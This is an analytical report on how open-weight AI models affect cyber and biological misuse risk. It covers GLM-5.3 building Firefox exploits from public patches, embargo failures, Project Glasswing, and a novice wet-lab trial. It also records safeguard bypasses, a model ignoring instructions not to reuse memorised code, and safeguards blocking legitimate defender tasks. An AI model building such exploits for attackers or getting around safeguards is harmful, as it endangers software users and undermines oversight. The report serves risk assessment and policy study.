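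In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 performed well below the best closed models. Baptista and Chen reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each step from a flaw toward full control of a program, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai also counted how many attack-building tasks each model could finish in a fixed time. GLM-5.3 finished 105 in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247, so the extra time helped Mythos 5 more.

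GLM-5.3 was, however, a large advance over earlier open models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that had overtaken GLM-5.2, scored 32% on ExploitBench in NIST's tests. That score is only roughly comparable with GLM-5.3's, which came from a different tester. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best closed models remained six to seven months ahead.

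High scores can overstate how well a model finds unknown flaws. Researchers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. It sometimes used that code as an early clue and sometimes to support a conclusion it had already reached. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to.

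GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the highest published result in September 2026, according to an essay on the programming blog jyn.dev. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce flaws that open-source projects have already fixed, given the source code and a description of each flaw. Pesoli and colleagues warn that success at reproducing known flaws is weak evidence about the cost of discovering new ones, because the hardest part of the search is already done. But an attacker who exploits the patch gap has the same advantage, since the published fix shows where to look.

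### Epoch AI's patch-gap experiment

Epoch AI, a research group, tested this kind of attack on Firefox in autumn 2026 (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and they ran the attacks offline. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

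GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Its fastest success took 12 hours, and each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work. The researchers had presented it as a security exercise, but their requests otherwise resembled those of a real attacker.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early tests and building a realistic environment. Some of that money went toward answering research questions, so a criminal might need less. An attacker who spent $100,000 on preparation and could reuse the setup for fifty weekly releases would spend about $3,000 per release in total. An organized criminal group could afford that, though a curious teenager probably couldn't.

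Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the team spent about another $100,000 on them. So GLM-5.3 can't always use the published fixes for a widely used browser to break into it. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attack might succeed with better instructions or a more capable open model.

Closing the patch gap alone would not have fully protected Firefox either, because the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on October 27. That should make later attacks of this kind harder. The discovery also shows that Mozilla's large repair effort in the spring had not removed every serious flaw that an open model could exploit.

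The experiment is strong evidence of marginal risk for this one kind of attack. Before the open release of GLM-5.3, an attacker needed either considerable expertise or special access to a closed model. The release removed both requirements. Ament and colleagues decline to say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

The experiment also doesn't show how often criminals would choose such an attack. They have other ways to break in, and Pesoli and colleagues argue that they pick the cheapest reliable one. In the breaches that Verizon analyzed for its 2025 report, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% of cases, by abusing login details in 22% and by phishing in 16%. Only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 were confirmed to have been exploited by the end of the year. Attackers already had far more flaws available than they used, so a larger supply need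 not produce a proportional rise in break-ins. But many of the unused flaws could become worth exploiting if exploits became cheaper and faster to develop.

Attackers were already fast before open models reached this level. The security company VulnCheck counted 884 vulnerabilities whose first known attack came in 2025, and 29% of them were attacked on or before the day they entered the public catalogue. Installing patches faster would not have protected the earliest victims of those attacks, but it could have helped with the other 71%, where defenders had some time after publication. Models such as GLM-5.3 could shorten that time.

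### The PHP embargo

To keep the patch gap short, developers often share a serious flaw privately with major suppliers and agree on a date when everyone will release the fix, an arrangement called an embargo. It works only until someone leaks the flaw or an outsider finds it.

A wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026 included two in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of a large share of the world's websites. At least one of them let an attacker take over the computer behind a site. Researchers had found both with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity and announced that it would release fixes at 14:00 UTC on October 21. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects statements from the people involved.

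Dan Lorenc, whose company supplies ready-built software, learned the previous Friday that a disclosure was coming. That night, before receiving the full details, Lorenc's team used a leading AI model and a very basic prompt to find the same problem. The team received the details on Saturday and helped test the fixes. Lorenc later decided to ship repaired versions early, and the embargo broke more than six hours before the planned release. Lorenc apologized to PHP's maintainers for the added stress.

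Amazon reported attacks starting on October 17, four days before the planned disclosure, so some attackers already knew about the flaws. Keeping to the embargo would have protected sites only from attackers who did not yet know. Lorenc's choice to ship early was therefore less reckless than breaking an embargo might suggest, although it left other suppliers with less time.

Website operators improvised in the meantime. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, and several other sites went offline until they could install the fix. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, saw attacks soon after the announcement and briefly shut down. Its versions of PHP were too old for the standard fix, so its staff used Claude to write fixes for those versions. Before bringing the site back online, they also simulated attacks using models on their own machines.

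None of these accounts identifies the attackers' tools, so open models may have played no part in the attacks. The PHP case is better evidence about embargoes. The main flaw had existed for 14 years, and someone had noticed it in 2024 without recognizing how serious it was. By 2026, a team that knew only that PHP had a serious flaw could find it in a night. Once open models can do the same, an embargo of several weeks will protect users much less than it used to.

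### Systems that get patches late or never

Browsers are among the easier programs to patch, because one company controls the updates and most copies install them automatically. But if 95% of Firefox's 200 million users updated within a week, 10 million would still be running the old version.

Machines that control physical processes take longer to patch. A factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and a power company may have to send an engineer to each site. Hospitals often need the manufacturer's approval before changing the software on a scanner or an infusion pump, and they cannot take a device away from a patient who is using it. The jyn.dev essay argues that deploying a fix has become harder than writing one, and that a corrected version of one operating system does not help a power grid still running Windows Server 2012.

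Other systems never receive a fix. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, or the only person who understood the program may have stopped maintaining it. The Internet Archive's experience suggests that AI can help by adapting a fix to an old version of a program. But the Archive had capable staff, access to its own code and a reason to act immediately. The owner of a ten-year-old internet-connected camera probably has none of these, and may not know that the camera is vulnerable.

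For these systems, defenders have to limit what an attacker can do after breaking in. A hospital can keep its scanners on a separate network, so someone who takes over an office computer can't reach them. It can also keep tested backups and practice restoring its systems from scratch. In the formula for expected harm, such measures mainly reduce the damage per success. They also work against flaws nobody has discovered yet.

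### Closing the patch gap

Shipping updates more often is the most direct remedy. Suppose a fix becomes public seven days before users receive it, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. Users are then exposed for five days. If the developer cuts the patch gap to two days, this attacker has no time left to use the exploit, but one who needs only 12 hours, as GLM-5.3 did in its fastest run, still has a day and a half. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow.

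Developers can also keep a fix private until they release it, though this is awkward for open-source projects, whose contributors normally review each other's changes in public. The fix also stays hidden only until release. Anthropic has shown that Mythos Preview can work out what changed in Windows from the compiled program, without the source code. Epoch has not tested whether open models can do this too, but it expects the threat to grow as they improve. If they can, attackers could still use the fix to find and exploit the flaw before users install the update, even if it was kept private until release.

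Patching quickly is risky because an update that has had little testing may break the system it was meant to protect. A browser maker can withdraw a faulty version within hours, but a power company has good reason to try an update on a few machines first, which leaves the others exposed for longer. The jyn.dev essay recommends frequent updates for critical infrastructure, but it also recommends that they require physical access, so that attackers cannot use the update system to get in. An operator with thousands of remote sites would struggle to update often if every update required physical access.

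Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go prevent some flaws from arising at all. Programs written in C or C++ can accidentally read or overwrite memory they should not touch, and one of the Firefox attacks in Epoch's experiment began with such a flaw. Rust and Go rule out most of these mistakes, but they do not stop a programmer from giving the wrong user permission to open a file. Pesoli and colleagues consider such logic errors harder to search for systematically, because each depends on what the program is supposed to do.

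Writing new code in a safer programming language takes relatively little effort, but browsers and operating systems already contain many millions of lines written over decades. AI could speed up rewriting that code. The new versions would still have to be tested, released and installed, and machines that cannot take a small patch today are unlikely to receive a completely rewritten program soon.

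## Do open models help defenders as much as attackers?

Supporters of open release argue that open models strengthen defenders, because the model that turned Firefox's fixes into attacks can also search a company's own code for flaws. Open models do help organizations that own their software and can repair it quickly. But many of the largest of these already had stronger closed models in 2026, so open models added little for them. Smaller defenders gained more, though many lacked the staff to act on what a model found.

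### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Defenders can download the same model as attackers.
2. Defenders have source code, system logs and legal permission to test their systems, which attackers usually lack.
3. Defenders can run the model privately and cheaply.
4. There are more defenders than attackers.

Even if all four are true, open models may help defenders less than attackers. Marginal risk should be measured against a world in which defenders use closed models, not one in which they have no AI. A bank that already scans its code with a closed model gains little from an open model of the same strength, while a criminal whom the closed model's developer would have cut off gains much more.

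Attackers and defenders can both download an open model's weights, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that a defender has to deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to favor defenders, who can use it to analyze signals from inside their own systems at machine speed. At one bank, Claude Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The criminal had no comparable view of the bank's systems. However, Mythos Preview is a closed model, and Kapoor and colleagues expect defenders to have this advantage whether the model is open or closed. The advantage is therefore a reason to give defenders AI, but not necessarily to publish the weights. It is also smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the code too.

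The best argument for open weights in particular is that a company can run an open model without sending its code to anyone, and no provider can refuse the work. Axios reported that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. Access to closed models can also end suddenly. In June 2026, the White House placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew both because compliance was too complex, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot safely depend on a few closed providers.

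Open models give attackers the same privacy and price as defenders. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe warns that restrictions hold back startups and independent researchers who work for defenders. He also argues, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that privately run models could help criminal groups with many parts of their work at once.

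Defenders outnumber attackers, but one attacker can target thousands of organizations, and most of those organizations cannot defend one another. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines "trailing-edge" organizations, where people still do defensive work by hand while attackers gain from AI. Attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit, so a poorly defended company may have been safe mainly because nobody had time to attack it, and cheap AI labor weakens that protection.

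### Project Glasswing

The rival policy, differential access, gives vetted defenders a capability before, or instead of, the public. Anthropic adopted it for Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The launch partners of *Project Glasswing* (2026) included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

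By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic raised the overall count to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities, found between April and July. That figure came from a survey of only some partners.

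Project Glasswing's first group included few organizations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, partly to fill these gaps, but it acknowledges in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the expanded program reached about one in a thousand. That fraction understates the program's benefit, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is protected from that flaw. But the update doesn't help a hospital find the mistakes in how it configured its own network.

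Researchers outside the program could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). They could also use Anthropic's public models, although safeguards blocked some security work.

In October, Anthropic opened a broader program with three levels of access:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing malicious software.
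- **Red Team Access** adds authorized simulated attacks.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of verified organizations.

In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, the safeguards blocked every task for users outside the program and 46 for those with Defense Access. They blocked none for those with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. A defender with only Defense Access may therefore be unable to check whether an attack would work, while a criminal can use an open model to try it. Blocking fewer tasks would help that defender, but it would also make vetting mistakes more dangerous.

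### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing gave defenders a head start in finding flaws, but open-source projects could not fix them nearly as fast. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, though many of the reports were still recent. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

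The gap was wider by November. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

| | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. The reports came from a newer Anthropic scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so the rejection rate does not apply to all of Glasswing.

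VulnCheck's count of fixes also covers only part of the program. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source findings, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without appearing in the record. Organizations that fix their own code can patch much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

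VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and it questioned whether the flaws were useful to attackers. But the number could equally be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time, which is the program's purpose.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a defender first chooses how much to invest in discovering flaws and in responding to them, and an attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by putting all the additional investment into response. Compared with a plan that can improve only discovery, this cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's own units. The exact values depend on the chosen parameters, but they illustrate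 why giving everyone a better bug finder may do little for a project that already has a backlog of flaws to fix.

### Z.ai's "open shield"

Z.ai takes the opposite view from Anthropic and argues that defenders need open tools. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". When it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published a disclosure site listing more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had found, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and others were in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for maintainers who asked.

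These discoveries show that GLM models can do useful defensive work on important software. But Z.ai announced them before it published GLM-5.3's weights. A company can also scan other people's code and report the flaws while keeping its model closed, as Anthropic did. Evidence for open release would have to include flaws that defenders found and fixed because they could run the model themselves. Hugging Face's investigation comes closer to this, but it is only one case.

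Comparing Z.ai's 2,400 flaws with Glasswing's 10,000 doesn't show which policy works better, because the two programs searched different software, had different budgets and counted flaws differently. Neither total measures how many users received a fix.

### Did defenders keep the better tools?

Kapoor and colleagues based their 2024 conclusion about software on the assumptions that defenders would have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between offense and defense.

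In 2026, the assumption about access held for a minority of defenders. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview months before any comparable open model existed. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to a closed model from February.

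In Z.ai's tests, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 at finding and confirming known flaws but trailed far behind it at building working attacks. This gap favors defenders somewhat, since they can often repair a flaw without building a full attack. But GLM-5.3 could already build some complete attacks, so attackers could still benefit from it.

Defenders without special access had no such lead. They could use the same open model as the attackers, or a closed model that might block their work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It concludes that the agencies no longer think it possible to limit these capabilities to benign users. If they are right, differential access can give defenders time,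 but not a permanent advantage.

### Lambert and "Black October"

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn 2026 that even an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He expected security incidents to increase, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

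A wave of critical disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". It included the PHP flaws and others in GitLab, a service for managing code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software. He said his underlying view was closer to the idea that open models balance offense and defense.

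Some critics replied that people worried about AI safety had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered by quoting statements from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had warned that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert considered more reasonable. Lambert thought the chaos had so far been confined to companies running large digital products, but accepted that this could change.

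The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. By late August, Glasswing's partners had spent more than four months finding and repairing flaws, so attackers faced better-defended software. Victims may also take months to discover a break-in. The October disclosures are also inconclusive, because nobody has established whether the attackers used open models.

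The effect of an open model also depends on what the defender could already use. Its release helps a small company without access to Mythos narrow the gap with well-equipped attackers, but it takes away much of a Glasswing partner's advantage over attackers.

### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a simple model of what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

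A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equally capable sides, the result rises and then falls:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

As attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws in a program, the attacker benefits at first, because each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them, so little remains to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. An equal improvement for both sides can therefore make a program less safe or safer, depending on how many flaws the defender has already found.

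An open release may not help attackers and defenders equally. Suppose defenders with closed models already find six of the ten flaws and attackers find two. This leaves attackers with an average of 0.8 usable flaws. If an open model raises attackers to five and defenders to seven, the average rises to 1.5. Defenders would have to find 8.4 flaws to bring it back to 0.8.

Defenders are better off if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may make this more likely, and the overlap might be even greater if both sides run the same open model. Duplicates in Anthropic's record rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which may be a sign of such overlap. VulnCheck interprets the duplicates as flaws that other people found and fixed while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

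But the formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, whereas most of the flaws Glasswing found in open-source software remained unfixed. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the defender finds 800 but fixes only 100. An attacker who finds 500 would have 100 usable flaws if the defender had fixed all 800, but has 450 with only 100 fixed. The formula also assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers keep adding code, and both that code and AI-written patches can introduce flaws.

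Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expect defenders to win in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether a single balance can describe cybersecurity, since which side appears to be ahead may depend on whether one measures the number of attacks, the damage or the cost. It argues that the practical goal is to shift conditions toward defense, regardless of who has the advantage.

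### Software patches and pathogens

The idea that openness helps defenders comes largely from computer security, where researchers often publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. In 2019, AI developers drew on this practice when debating whether OpenAI should publish the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that the lesson from computer security may not apply to AI research. They proposed asking whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it weren't published, whether each side can apply it, whether an effective defense exists, and how easily that defense can spread.

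"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) argues that people benefit most from a publication when they are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced the knowledge themselves. By the same logic, an open hacking model does little for an intelligence agency that already has elite hackers or a hospital with no security staff. It does much more for a moderately skilled criminal or a small security company.

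Shevlane and Dafoe found a reasonable case for disclosing software flaws because developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less. The case is weaker for factories and hospitals that cannot update quickly, and faster attacks have weakened it for browsers too.

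Biology may have no equivalent of a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe point to HIV, for which scientists still have no vaccine despite decades of research. Knowledge that helps someone make a dangerous virus may therefore do little to help others protect themselves. Defenders may struggle even if they have a better model than the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

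## How far do laboratory skill and materials hold back biological misuse?

A biological attacker has to make something physical, which a hacker mostly doesn't. In a 2025 trial, beginners with leading AI models completed a demanding series of laboratory tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet, so lack of skill still seemed to hold novices back. But the trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled beginners' success rate, the models it tested are now more than a year old, and it did not include people with laboratory training.

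### A defense that nobody built

Besides information, a biological attacker needs hands-on skill, equipment, materials that may be controlled, and enough time and money to recover from failed attempts without attracting attention. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intent and access to laboratories as well as on the model.

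Because an attacker must meet all of these requirements, help with only one has a limited effect. Suppose an attempt must meet five independent requirements, with a 30% chance of meeting each. The chance of meeting all five is about 0.24%. If AI raises the chance for one requirement to 90%, the overall chance only triples, to about 0.73%. If AI instead raises the chance for every requirement to 60%, the overall chance rises 32-fold, to nearly 8%.

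In the formula for expected harm, the need for laboratory skill and materials lowers the chance that an attempt would succeed if there were no defenses. It probably also reduces the number of attempts, since people who expect to fail may never start. It works much like a defense, though nobody designed it or pays to maintain it.

Governments can tighten controls on materials, for example through checks on DNA orders, but they can't make laboratory techniques harder to learn. The skill barrier therefore counts as an existing defense in Kapoor and colleagues' procedure, but it adds little to the ease of defense. If technology weakens this barrier, other protections will have to replace it.

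### Tacit knowledge

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down or teach in words. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* emphasizes the muscle and sense memory that scientists acquire through hands-on mentorship. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that instructions from an AI model don't give people this skill, and that the instructions sometimes contain critical errors a non-expert can't recognize.

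Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often an attacker would face a problem only an expert could solve.

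### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, 76 who could use the internet but no AI and 77 who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety filters that normally screen requests about biology.

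Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a safer virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for individual tasks:

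| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

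Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress. But someone who abandons a task early also misses every later step, so the 21 results are not independent.

### Limits of the null result

With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

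Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is consistent with a modest benefit or none, but makes a very large benefit unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real novice would probably find the whole project harder. But a determined attacker could spend far more than 156 hours on it and study between sessions, which the participants were not allowed to do.

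Lack of manual skill does not explain all the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had recorded 56 participants as requesting the correct materials, but many had also requested incorrect ones. In their final attempt, only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

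If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This calculation probably overstates what better advice could achieve, since people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the lab. But choosing the materials required only a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

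### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for completing the core tasks:

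| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists overestimated beginners the most, perhaps because the work had become routine for them. Yet their median forecasts with and without AI imply that it would raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Virologists may have been more wrong about how hard the tasks were than about how much AI would help.

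The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They evidently expected a fivefold gain in novices' success to raise the risk by much less than five times, which makes sense if other hurdles remain.

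They predicted that 7% of participants using AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts assume slow progress, but Parry and colleagues note that AI has recently improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped novices much more when they worked only on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience worked on coding problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results.

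According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, novices' accuracy was only about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even with AI they got most answers wrong. The study had few participants, and the models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

Both studies used models from about the same period, so better AI doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave participants a defined problem and scored the answer. Active Site's participants had to work out which problem they faced, ask about it, notice if the advice was wrong and do the lab work by hand, several times in a row. A model can therefore greatly improve answers to individual questions without getting many more novices through the whole workflow.

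The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes evidence on both planning and laboratory work. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, but that task involved no laboratory work. In internal studies, novices with AI also succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. The institute has not published enough detail to explain the difference, and its report gives no success rate for novices without AI.

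### Newer models and open releases

Researchers do not appear to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and developers released four leading models while it ran. In an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organizers proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use before each release.

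The essay limits this proposal to releases that developers can reverse. That excludes open-weight models, for which waiting for the next trial is much riskier.

The trial is a reasonable guide to an open model of mid-2025 strength, because its models ran without safety filters. But it compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so an equally capable open model would have added little for them.

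Developers of closed models are strengthening their safeguards against biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get around one closed model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours to get around those of another model released six months later. As closed models become harder to misuse, an open model of the same ability adds more risk.

### Video, hired laboratories and robots

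Besides better advice, visual help could weaken the skill barrier. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show movements that text describes poorly. AI models are also getting better at interpreting images. In mid-2025, the UK AI Security Institute first saw models beat experts at answering questions about photographs of laboratory problems. Yet 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image, so novices may already have had more help available than they used.

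Someone without laboratory skill could also pay for it. Contract laboratories carry out experiments for customers, and cloud laboratories let customers run automated equipment remotely. Either could make up for a customer's lack of skill, but the laboratory can also verify who the customer is, ask what the work is for and refuse it. Hired laboratories therefore weaken a barrier that needed no enforcement, and protection comes to depend on someone carrying out these checks.

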